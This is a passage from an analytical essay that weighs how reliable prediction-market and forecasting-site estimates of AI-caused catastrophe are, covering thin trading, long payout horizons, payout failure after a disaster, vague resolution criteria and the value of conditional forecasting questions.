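The ten-million-death question had nine traders and 262 units of play money behind it, so one person could have moved its probability by several points. Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but that record can only come from questions that have already resolved, which excludes any for 2040.

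Markets with more traders seem to have more sensible prices. In July 2025, Manifold's prices for an incident causing $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths were 53% by the end of 2028, 55% by the end of 2029 and 71% by the end of 2030. It makes little sense for the probability to rise by only 2 points in 2029 and then by 16 in 2030. By October the prices rose much more evenly, at 54%, 62% and 71%. That market had 71 traders. Its price for an incident by the end of 2025 had also fallen from 15% to 8%, as it should when the year is running out and no incident has happened.

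Long waits for a payout are harder to fix. Suppose a trader in April 2025 thought the chance of a ten-million-death disaster was 10%, not 18%. By that estimate, a No share that cost 82 had a 90% chance of paying 100, for an expected gain of about 10% by January 2040, or less than 0.7% a year. Every trader on the site could have thought 18% was nearly double the right figure and still had a better use for their money. Switching to real money would not help, since traders could earn interest on it elsewhere. Metaculus avoids the problem because its forecasters stake nothing, though they have less reason to correct each other.

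A prediction market can't pay out after human extinction, and a smaller disaster may also be enough to stop payment. A commenter on another Manifold question doubted that many people expect the site to exist after a billion deaths. This could explain why the price at the top of McDuck's ladder drops from 16% for 100 million deaths to 7% for a billion. Suppose the true chance of a billion deaths was also 16%, and the site would survive only half of those disasters. Among the futures in which anyone gets paid, the chance of a Yes would be 8 out of 92, or about 9%, which is close to the actual price. The drop could therefore have come from traders who thought a billion deaths much less likely than 100 million, or from traders who thought any disaster that killed 100 million people would also kill a billion.

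Vague resolution criteria also lower a prediction market's price. If a disaster has a 20% chance of happening, and onlookers would agree to blame the AI in only 60% of such cases, a Yes is worth 12%. The price is a forecast of how the question will resolve, which can differ from what will happen. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction sites constantly try to catch people out by gaming resolution criteria. He considers AI forecasters a better source because they now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but adds that we don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of question. The four models on the risk dashboard gave probabilities from 1.5% to 7.5% for a catastrophe by 2050, and nobody will be able to score those forecasts for a long time.

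Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, objects to putting a probability on doom at all. He mocks the habit of making up a number, citing an Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. His criticism is fair for a single estimate of extinction risk, since nobody would be left to check it after an extinction. It is less fair for lower severity thresholds, because an AI accident that killed 100 or 1,000 people would be recorded, and most forecasters would still be alive to compare their estimates with what happened.

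Whether a less severe catastrophe occurs may also inform estimates of the most severe ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had eight superforecasters rate questions by how much they expected each answer to change their estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The top-rated question, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the highest possible value. The best of the popular questions from forecasting sites scored 0.3%. The group was small, and nobody has tested its members' forecasts of how their own opinions would change.

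The age of a forecast is its easiest weakness to overlook. McDuck's prices date from fifteen months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the higher Metaculus forecast rose from 25% to 40% within a year, though the question's wording didn't change.
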